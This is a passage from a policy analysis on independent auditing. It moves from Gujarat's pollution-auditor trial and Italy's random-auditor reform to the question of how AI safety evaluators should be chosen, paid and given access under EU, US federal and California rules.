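The share of readings within the legal limit barely changed, because the dirtiest factories made nearly all the cuts. Factories slightly over the limit had little reason to cut, even with an honest auditor, because the regulator rarely threatened them with closure or cut off their utilities. It did so in under 10% of cases when its own inspectors found pollution less than 1.5 times the limit, compared with more than 70% when they found pollution above ten times the limit.

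### Which element did the work?

The trial can't separate the effects of the new system's parts, because every factory in that system got all of them. The sample of 473 factories was too small to test each part separately, and the researchers expected the parts to depend on one another. Without repeat measurements, an auditor could keep the higher fee and still invent the readings. If factories could still choose their auditors, lenient auditors would still win business, whatever the rechecks found. And an auditor assigned at random but paid less than the work costs would have to skip some of it.

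Auditors in the new system reported higher pollution from the first season, a year before their pay depended on accuracy, so the first three elements had an effect without the bonus. When the bonus began, reported pollution rose by another 0.26 standard deviations relative to the old system. But the researchers did not randomise the bonus. They also showed auditors their first-year accuracy scores when they introduced it, so some auditors may have responded to learning that someone could see their errors.

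There is weaker evidence that rechecks help on their own. In the old system, auditors reported more accurately after the colleges had rechecked one of their factories, apparently because they realised it could happen again.

A reform in Italy came closer to isolating the effect of random assignment. Italian towns must have their accounts audited, and until 2012 mayors in effect chose the auditors. A law then replaced their choice with a random draw as each auditor's three-year term ended, and left the rules on pay unchanged. The share of auditors serving a second term in the same town fell from 57% to about 1%.

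Two studies of this reform found opposite effects on towns' budget surpluses. Vannutelli (2022), in *From Lapdogs to Watchdogs*, found that surpluses rose by 8% and debt repayments by 9%, mainly because towns collected more property tax. The effect was larger where the previous auditor had been in a first term and so could still hope for reappointment. Barone, Conti and colleagues (2020), in *Auditors' Conflict of Interest*, found that reported surpluses fell, and concluded that towns had stopped exaggerating them. In central and southern Italy, they also found fewer of the unusual digit patterns that invented figures tend to produce.

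The studies defined surpluses differently and compared different sets of towns, which may explain why their results conflict. Both conclude that random assignment made auditors more independent. But nobody remeasured the towns' finances the way the colleges remeasured Gujarat's pollution, so it's hard to tell whether the reform changed the finances or how honestly the towns reported them. The Italian evidence for random assignment is therefore much weaker than the Gujarat evidence for the whole package of reforms.

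### After the trial

Gujarat adopted much of what the trial tested. According to 3ie (2019), a research organisation that helped fund the trial, the board in 2012 approved random assignment of auditors, a set fee and rechecks by academic auditors, and introduced them in January 2015. Software now assigns the auditors, so officials can't steer a friendly one to a factory. Factories pay for the audits again, but at the set fee.

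India's national auditor later found serious weaknesses in the scheme. CAG of India's *Other important issues*, a chapter of its 2022 report on air pollution in Gujarat, describes a check of 26 audit reports from 2017 to 2019. Only six estimated the total quantity of air pollution, and five of those got it wrong. Auditors' readings also differed from those of the board's inspections and automatic monitors. Some mismatch is normal, because emissions vary from day to day, and many of these plants were much larger than the ones in the trial. But the board had not raised the missing figures with the auditors. Independent audits achieve little if the regulator has no time to read them, and the board had lost 223 posts in 2018 while its workload grew.

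Other authorities have copied parts of the model. An order from the Odisha State Pollution Control Board (2017) lets some factories skip routine inspections if they submit an audit. The board picks the auditor at random and pays for the audit, and the factory pays the board a fixed fee. India's national audit rules of 2025 also assign auditors at random, according to Vision IAS's *Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change notifies Environment Audit Rules, 2025* (2025).

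Researchers and officials later tested a market in pollution permits in the city of Surat. The market relies on automatic monitors that send live readings from factory chimneys, which leaves less for an auditor to misreport. J-PAL reports that factories in the market emitted 20–30% less than others.

### What would carry over to AI

The Gujarat researchers warn that their results may not apply to other industries. Pollution auditing had four advantages that AI evaluation mostly lacks: an agreed way to measure pollution, a legal limit on it, cheap repeat measurements, and dozens of firms able to do the audits. Some parts of the trial depend on these advantages more than others.

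| Element | Agreed measurement | Legal limit | Cheap repeats | Many similar auditors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random assignment | Not needed | Not needed | Not needed | Needed |
| Pooled payment | Helps in setting the fee | Not needed | Not needed | Not needed |
| Repeat measurement | Needed | Not needed | Needed | A second capable tester is enough |
| Pay for accuracy | Needed | Not needed | Needed | Helps in ranking auditors |

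Of the Gujarat reforms, random assignment could help AI evaluation the most, because it would make evaluators less dependent on developers for access. A developer that had to admit whichever evaluator it was assigned couldn't punish a harsh report by withholding the next invitation. This depends more on the legal power to make developers comply than on random selection. Gujarat's factories accepted their assigned auditors because the regulator could shut the factories down.

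Random assignment, however, requires several qualified candidates. Gujarat had 42 auditing firms in the trial's first year, and more volunteered than the new system could use. AI has far fewer qualified evaluators, and a specialist in biological weapons can't replace one in hacking. If only two groups can do a test, the assignment is nearly predictable, and the weaker group may miss a danger that the stronger one would have found. Vannutelli found that the Italian reform worked better where the auditors had more expertise, so random assignment that ignores skill could lose some of the benefit of independence. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for more than a year where they need time to learn a client's business, which would suit AI evaluators who have to learn a developer's systems.

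Pooled payment is easier to apply to AI evaluation. It would remove the developer's power over the fee, which matters for evaluators such as Apollo Research that charge for their work, but the developer would still control access to the model. The fee would also be harder to set than for a pollution audit, which involves a known number of samples, because testers can nearly always try harder to elicit an ability. If a flat fee had to cover computing costs, an evaluator would save money by stopping early.

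Measurements are in one way easier to repeat for AI, because a developer can give a second team an exact copy of the model, while a factory's emissions may change within days. If the second team uses the same prompts, tools and number of attempts, a large gap between the scores suggests that someone made a mistake or misreported the result. But this checks only whether the first team described its test honestly, since a test that was too weak will give the same low score again.

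The second team could instead try to get the highest score it can. If it finds a dangerous ability that the first team missed, the first result was wrong, but the first team may have been less skilled rather than too lenient. Google's Project Zero got far higher hacking scores than Meta from the same model, though neither had cheated. If both teams get low scores, both may have tested badly, so the second result doesn't confirm the first. In Gujarat, by contrast, a repeat reading could show that a factory was clean as well as that it wasn't.

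Random checks also deter less when there are few visits or reports to check. Suppose each visit or report has an independent 20% chance of being rechecked. An auditor who falsifies 10 visits in a year has an 89% chance (1 − 0.8<sup>10</sup>) that at least one of them will be rechecked, while an AI evaluator that softens one important report has a 20% chance. Deterring the evaluator as strongly would require rechecking nearly every report, and each recheck could occupy scarce experts for weeks.

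Paying for accuracy is the part of the Gujarat experiment that transfers worst to AI evaluation. The auditors there could earn the bonus only by matching a trustworthy second reading. AI evaluators paid for matching another team's score would have reason to use the same standard methods, and a team that found something everyone else had missed would lose its bonus.

None of the four elements needs a legal limit to make auditors more honest, but a limit makes suspect results easier to detect. The researchers could spot the clustering only because hundreds of factories reported comparable numbers against the same standard. AI developers set their own thresholds, often without a number, so outsiders can't look for results suspiciously close to the threshold.

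Penalties also determined whether more honest audits reduced pollution. Factories slightly over Gujarat's limit got more honest audits but went on polluting much as before. An AI developer could likewise carry on much as before after an accurate report if it faced no penalty for crossing its own threshold.

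## Rules on who chooses the evaluator

In Gujarat, the regulator chose the auditors and could shut down a factory that refused one. Most rules for AI developers let the developer choose its evaluator, but are meant to limit what it can gain by choosing a lenient or unskilled one. They differ in who pays the evaluator, what it examines, who reads its findings and what happens if the developer refuses access.

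### The EU's code of practice

The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", such as help with biological weapons or loss of human control over a model. The voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, sets out one way to comply. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, Meta declined, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Companies that don't sign must show in some other way that they comply with the act.

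Signatories agree to have qualified, independent outside evaluators test their models, in addition to running their own tests. The developer chooses the evaluator but has to justify the choice to the European Commission's AI Office. The developer also agrees not to store and analyse the evaluator's test runs without permission, which makes it harder to train a model on the test questions.

The code has two exceptions. Under one, a developer can skip the outside evaluation if a model is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one that meets the code's conditions. The new model must score no higher on relevant benchmarks, apart from a negligible margin, and the developer must know of no other difference that would increase the risk. This avoids repeating expensive tests for a minor update. But the developer makes the comparison itself, so no outside evaluator would be there to notice a difference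 the benchmarks miss. For example, if two models both answer 95% of the questions in a biology quiz, they look equally safe, even if only the newer one could guide a novice through the laboratory work.

The other exception applies when a developer can't find a qualified evaluator despite starting its search early. One example the code gives of a reasonable effort is a public call open for 20 business days. The developer must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. With so few qualified evaluators, some such exception is probably necessary. But the developer writes the terms of the call. If it offers a week of access and demands the right to block publication, good evaluators may decline, and the developer can report that it found nobody. The AI Office can question this account, because the developer has to explain why no outsider took part.

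The act also lets the Commission evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, regardless of which evaluator the developer chose. It can do this if the company's information is insufficient or if it is investigating a systemic risk. Since 2 August 2026, it has been able to fine a company that refuses access up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For OpenAI, with revenue of about $40 billion, the maximum would be about $1.2 billion.

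### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a one-page accord. Each company promised internal controls, an internal team to check them, assessments by an independent external auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee to receive the reports.

The National Law Review points out that the accord, which Trump called "morally binding", creates no legal requirement and no penalties. It sets no qualifications for auditors, no test of their independence and no duty to publish their findings. The government doesn't select or approve the auditors. Each company can therefore choose its auditor and negotiate the terms.

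The auditor also has a narrow task, which is to check whether controls, monitoring and detection are "operating as intended" (The Western Journal, *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, 2026). A control can work as intended and still be too weak. For example, an auditor might confirm that a filter blocks every phrase on the company's list, although attackers can get round it by rephrasing their requests. Similarly, Boeing and the Federal Aviation Administration followed the established process for the 737 MAX and still missed the danger.

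The companies agreed to the accord's first deadlines on 3 December, at a meeting with the administration's AI task force. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) quotes the White House as saying that each company would hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026. The companies also committed to having minimum internal standards for their controls by 31 January 2027, and will aim to have a board committee review compliance by then. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

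Under this timetable, a company could sign a contract with its auditor a month before settling the standards the auditor will check. An auditor hired that early could help improve those standards, but would then be judging its own advice.

Trump told reporters that the companies would be "policing each other" (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*). The companies have agreed to meet regularly to develop standards, but the accord does not give any of them the right to see another's audit.

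The accord doesn't settle who within the company chooses the auditor. The board committee could become more useful if it also made that choice. Since the accounting scandals of the early 2000s, US law has required the independent audit committees of listed companies, not their managers, to hire the financial auditor. Scott Kupor, a vice chair of the task force, suggested in October that auditors could report to boards while officials kept the ability to verify compliance and pursue enforcement, according to MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness*.

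### The FRONTIER Act

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, contains a much more detailed plan. Its sponsors are Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. The bill would require two kinds of outside examination.

Developers with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years would hire an auditor each year to check whether they follow their own safety frameworks. Neither the auditor nor the developer could have a financial interest in the other. The developer could pay for the audit, but the fee couldn't depend on the result.

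Companies with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending would also have to hire a licensed independent verification organisation to judge whether their frameworks and other safety practices are good enough. The review would include models that a company uses only internally.

The bill defines "good enough" as ensuring that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. That is a weak standard for a very profitable technology. If a model's expected benefits were $500 billion, a strict and honest verifier could approve it with an expected catastrophic loss of $400 billion, even if the benefits went mainly to the company's customers and the losses fell on other people.

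A new Under Secretary of Commerce would license verifiers that had shown their independence from the AI industry and proposed adequate methods. The developer would choose among them. The bill leaves the verifiers' conflict-of-interest rules to the Under Secretary. It prohibits fees that depend on results for the annual auditors but not for the verifiers, and it doesn't set how long a developer must keep the same verifier. Unless the Under Secretary closed these gaps, a developer could replace a strict verifier after its first report.

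The developer would have less influence over the report itself. At least every six months, the verifier would send its findings to the government and the developer at the same time, so the developer's lawyers couldn't ask for changes before the government saw the findings. The public would get a redacted version. If federal officials or participating state attorneys general thought the redactions went too far, they could ask the Under Secretary to review them.

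The verifier would be entitled to unredacted records, systems and staff interviews, subject to narrow security rules, and its report would have to describe any material limit on its access. A developer that refused access would face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation per day. OpenAI's revenue of $40 billion a year is about $110 million a day, so it could easily afford one such penalty. The Attorney General could also ask a court to order access, which would probably deter refusals more than the penalty would.

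The bill has been in committee since 23 July, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which lists no later action. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that Trahan is reworking the bill and may go ahead without Obernolte. If this Congress doesn't pass the bill before its term ends in early January, a member will have to reintroduce it.

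Even if the bill passed quickly, verification would not start soon. The Under Secretary would have 180 days to write the licensing rules, and developers would have a year to hire a verifier after the first one with spare capacity was licensed. If the bill became law in March 2027 and that licence came six months after the rules, developers could wait until about March 2029 to hire a verifier.

### California's laws

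California has passed several laws on AI safety, but none requires a developer to hire an outside evaluator. SB 1047 would have required annual third-party audits from 2026, according to LegiPlex, but the governor vetoed it in 2024. Wilson Sonsini's *California Enacts Major AI Safety Legislation for Frontier AI Developers* (2025) describes its successor, SB 53, as pared back. SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. It requires large developers to summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk and describe any third-party evaluations, according to Law Commentary's *California Enacts AI Safety Disclosure Law Targeting “Frontier” Model Developers*. A developer that used no outside evaluator can comply by stating that it used none.

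SB 53 also protects whistleblowers who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, a group that should include most members of an internal evaluation team. They can report serious dangers to the state attorney general, a federal authority or certain people within the company. Particle's *California Enacts First-of-Its-Kind Frontier AI Transparency Law* mentions anonymous internal reports, court injunctions against retaliation, and the recovery of legal fees.

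SB 53 doesn't list outside evaluators among the people an employee can safely tell. An OpenAI engineer who warned METR about an alarming training run would have no clear protection under the law, although other laws might help her. She would be safer taking the warning to the attorney general, whose staff might understand it less well. Extending the list to evaluators with an access agreement would be a simple improvement.

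In September 2026, California enacted two more laws, both about evaluators. The first, SB 813, creates an official designation for independent verification organisations and gives a state agency until 1 January 2028 to develop the criteria (GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026). Designated organisations can charge the companies they assess reasonable market rates, as long as the payment doesn't depend on the result. The law explicitly does not require any developer to use them.

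An audit under SB 813's standards can count as evidence in a lawsuit over harm from an AI system, but it doesn't settle the case. Under an early draft, described in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), courts would have presumed that a developer had taken reasonable care if its model was certified at the time of the injury, unless the plaintiff proved otherwise. That would have given developers a strong reason to get certified and an equally strong reason to look for a lenient certifier, and the final law reduces both incentives.

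The other law, AB 1405, creates a public register of AI auditors by January 2029. From then on, only registered auditors can carry out audits that the law covers. Auditors can't have interests that would reasonably be expected to impair their independence, or retaliate against staff for certain kinds of whistleblowing. The ban on retaliation would help an evaluator's employee who thinks her manager has softened a report to please a client.

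AB 1405's limits on job moves between auditors and the companies they audit became weaker as the bill went through the legislature. Early drafts barred auditors from taking a job with a company within 12 months of auditing it, and from auditing a company that had employed them in the previous 12 months. According to the official digest in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), the final version bars them from seeking or accepting a job with the company only while they are working on the audit. Credit analysts gave favourable ratings to their future employers shortly before moving, so this ban may be too short, because an auditor could still favour a company and apply for a job there once the audit ends.

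The FRONTIER Act could stop California from going further, because as introduced it would prevent states from imposing new duties on developers for third-party auditing, transparency about catastrophic risks or incident reporting. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office (2026) says this is aimed at laws such as SB 53 and similar laws in New York and Illinois. According to Lau and colleagues' account of the Politico report, Trahan's new version would override only state laws that are less strict.

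| | EU code | White House accord | FRONTIER Act verifier | California's SB 813 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Who chooses** | Developer, with reasons | Developer | Developer, from a licensed list | Developer, if it wants one |
| **Who pays** | Normally the developer | Normally the developer | Normally the developer | Developer may pay market rates |
| **Scope** | Systemic risks of a model | Whether controls work as intended | Whether catastrophic risk is acceptable | Agreed with the client |
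| **Who sees the findings** | Developer and AI Office | Board committee | Government and developer together; public gets a redacted version | No general duty to publish |
| **If the developer refuses** | AI Office can investigate under the AI Act | No legal penalty | Fines and court orders | No penalty |
| **Status in December 2026** | Voluntary, linked to a binding law | Voluntary | Bill in committee | Enacted; criteria due by 2028 |

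### Standards for evaluators

Evaluators can also set terms themselves. The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of independent testing organisations, has written AEF-1, a standard that sets minimum conditions for access, independence and transparency in third-party evaluations. If every capable evaluator insisted on these conditions, a developer couldn't get easier terms by approaching another evaluator. But AEF-1 has no legal force, so a new firm could win its first contract by accepting weaker conditions. Regulators could prevent this by recognising only evaluations that meet the standard.

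*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage and colleagues, January 2026) proposes a fuller system. Auditors would have to disclose their financial relationships, work under standard terms, and observe a cooling-off period when moving between a developer and an auditor. They would choose their own measures and criteria instead of checking the ones the company had picked. Companies could correct factual errors but not unduly influence the conclusions.

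Disclosure should at least cover any shares the auditor holds in the developer and the proportion of its income that the developer provides, so that readers can tell whether the auditor could survive losing the contract.

The paper also recommends four levels of assurance, so that readers know how much an audit can establish. At the lowest level, which matches the best current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. At the highest, auditors could rule out serious deception by the company, but Brundage and colleagues say this is not yet feasible. They want auditors to reach the second level soon at the most advanced developers, with more access to non-public information and less reliance on the company's word.

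An accreditation programme would decide who is qualified, and a separate body would check the auditors' work. The model for this body is the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which Congress created after the collapse of Enron to inspect the firms that audit listed companies. Brundage and colleagues want the AI equivalent to be a non-profit that can revoke accreditation and whose standards the government approves. It could re-examine a sample of audits, as the colleges did in Gujarat, so auditors would have to consider how a lenient report would look to someone other than the client.

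Some of the paper's contributors work for METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which would probably get more work and better access under such a system. These contributors know from experience which terms cause trouble, but their employers have a stake in the auditing that the paper supports, and developers may reasonably want a say in the standards.

### Who else could pay

All of these proposals would let developers keep paying their evaluators. Brundage and colleagues think this auditee-pays model puts auditors' independence at risk, and they call for urgent work on alternatives. The main candidates are funding from insurers, from a levy on developers, or from a pool run by a regulator.

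An insurer that covers harm from an AI model loses money if it underestimates the danger, so it has a direct reason to pay for a demanding test. The paper recommends that governments clarify which AI risks insurance covers and require developers that sell to them to have explicit cover.

But an insurer cares only about losses it would have to pay. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of causing $100 billion of damage and the policy pays at most $1 billion. The expected damage is $1 billion, but the insurer's expected loss is $10 million. It has no financial reason to spend more than that on finding and removing the danger. Insurers also compete for customers, so one that demands intrusive tests may lose a developer to one that doesn't. Insurers are therefore better suited to common, moderate losses than to catastrophes.

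A levy would charge every large developer a fixed share of its revenue and put the money in a central fund, so a developer couldn't cut its payment by complaining about a harsh report. Even a 0.1% levy on OpenAI's revenue would raise about $40 million a year, more than twice what METR thought its main lines of work could use in 2026. The FRONTIER Act already includes fees from developers to cover the cost of their registration, but not the cost of verification.

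A levy alone would still let developers choose lenient evaluators. A regulator's pool would combine the levy with assigned evaluators, much like the Gujarat system and the US Senate's abandoned proposal for rating agencies.

### Who else could choose

Supporters of the FRONTIER Act want verifiers to compete. Fathom (2026), a non-profit that developed the idea of independent verification organisations for AI, argues that a competitive market can keep up with the technology better than fixed rules can, if the government can revoke the licences of verifiers that do bad work. Competition could reward better methods. But developers are the verifiers' customers, so verifiers could also compete by being lenient, as licensed emissions stations in the United States did by passing more cars.

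The threat of losing a licence, like a rating agency's fear for its reputation, prevents this only if someone is likely enough to notice a bad assessment. The FRONTIER Act would let the Under Secretary order a further assessment at any time to reproduce or validate the first, which could make detection considerably more likely. Even without a disaster, a verifier could lose its licence if models it had approved turned out to have inadequate safeguards. It would keep the licence if it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate remedy that the developer ignored. This exception gives verifiers a good reason to put warnings in writing, though it might also encourage them to list every conceivable problem to protect themselves.

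The bill also protects verifiers from most lawsuits, which removes much of another deterrent. Someone harmed by a catastrophe could sue a licensed verifier only for death or serious injury caused by wilful misconduct, and would need clear and convincing evidence. Without some protection, few small organisations could risk assessing a model that might cause billions of dollars of damage. But under the bill, a careless verifier would risk little beyond losing its licence.

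Licensing could also leave developers with too few verifiers. *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents*, from the opinion newsletter Amuse on X, compares this to a city where only three firms can inspect bridges and each appointment takes nine months. A strict test of independence would make the shortage worse, because many of the people who know how to test frontier models have worked for a developer or sold services to one. The bill requires an annual government report on the number, capacity and independence of verifiers, which would at least reveal a shortage.

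Government evaluators don't depend on developers for business. They can also use classified information about weapons that few private firms are allowed to see. The same newsletter reports that Representative Josh Gottheimer wants mandatory government review of the most advanced models and has said that third-party audits alone aren't enough. So far, the US has only a voluntary scheme for government scrutiny of frontier models before release, which Trump ordered in June 2026, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026).

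The obvious danger is political pressure. The task force following up the White House accord is also responsible for keeping the United States ahead in AI, so its leaders have a reason to dislike findings that would delay an American model. A government could also be harsher on companies it considers unfriendly.

Under the FRONTIER Act, the Commerce Secretary would appoint the official who licenses verifiers and would have the final say on emergency orders to suspend a model. Recent events make political interference in these decisions easy to imagine. Lau and colleagues report that Trump lobbied Nvidia's board in November to reinstate its chief executive, and that House Democrats are investigating whether Nvidia holdings associated with the Commerce Secretary's family influenced his decisions. Neither matter involved an AI evaluation, and the investigation doesn't prove wrongdoing.

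Legislators could guard against this problem too by giving the head of an evaluation agency a fixed term, requiring the agency to publish its methods, and letting an outside body see the full results. They could also keep independent evaluators alongside the agency, so that neither a minister nor a developer could suppress every unwelcome finding.

Choosing the evaluator at random is harder for a developer or a politician to manipulate, but it may select a firm that can't do the work. Suppose a regulator's list has six firms, two that would find a particular biological danger 90% of the time and four that would find it only 30% of the time. A firm drawn at random would find the danger 50% of the time on average, compared with 90% if a conscientious developer picked one of the strong firms and 30% if a developer deliberately picked a weak one.

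In this example, random assignment works better than the developer's own choice only if the developer would pick a weak firm more than two-thirds of the time. If the regulator can identify the two strong firms and draws only from them, the assigned firm finds the danger 90% of the time. The result then depends on the regulator's ability to judge evaluators rather than on the developer's motives. The Center for Democracy and Technology, an American advocacy group, warns in *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) that it is still notoriously hard to build tests that reliably measure what assessors intend.

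A regulator could also combine the two methods. The developer would choose a main evaluator that knows its systems, and the regulator would assign a second one to recheck the most important conclusions. This would require more evaluators, who are scarce, but assigning an unsuitable one would do less harm because it wouldn't replace the main evaluator.

### When a developer refuses access

Every evaluation arrangement needs a rule for interpreting a developer's refusal of an evaluator's request. Assuming the worst encourages developers to disclose more, because a refusal then looks as bad as a terrible result. But some developers refuse for reasons unrelated to danger, such as a lawsuit, a customer's confidential data or a trade secret, and the rule then makes their ratings wrong.

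Suppose a private organisation rates developers' safety from 0 to 10, and their true scores are spread evenly over that range. The organisation rates a developer correctly if it gets access. Letting evaluators in is as bad for each developer as losing 3 points, because it takes staff time and risks leaks.

If the organisation gives all developers that refuse their average true score, only developers with true scores above 6 will open up. The others average 3, and a developer at exactly 6 does equally well either way, because 6 − 3 = 3. If the organisation gives those that refuse a score of 0 instead, every developer with a true score above 3 will open up.

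| Score for a refusal | Share of developers that refuse | Average error across all developers |
|---|---|---|
| Average of those that refuse | 60% | 0.9 points |
| 0, and developers respond | 30% | 0.45 points |
| 0, but nobody changes its decision | 60% | 1.8 points |

The harsh rule halves the average error if developers respond to it and doubles the error if they don't. Even if they do, it underrates those that still refuse by 1.5 points on average. A developer with excellent safeguards might also refuse because it has unusually valuable secrets, and it would get the same score as the most reckless developer.

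How developers respond probably depends on who uses the ratings. A company may ignore a low score from an organisation that few customers have heard of, but the same score would be much harder to ignore if insurers or government buyers relied on it.

The evaluator's requests also have to be reasonable. An evaluator could ask for every internal message a company has ever sent and then report that the company had refused to cooperate. A document such as AEF-1 could supply a standard list of what evaluators may normally request, which would help readers distinguish evasion from a sensible refusal.

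The EU code treats a missing evaluation as a source of extra uncertainty, which is fairer than assuming the worst but gives the developer less reason to cooperate. The FRONTIER Act avoids much of this dilemma by separating assessment from enforcement. The verifier would describe the missing access and give its best judgement, while fines and court orders would pressure the developer to provide access. A private evaluator cannot fine anyone, so its only way to pressure a developer that refuses access is through what it publishes.
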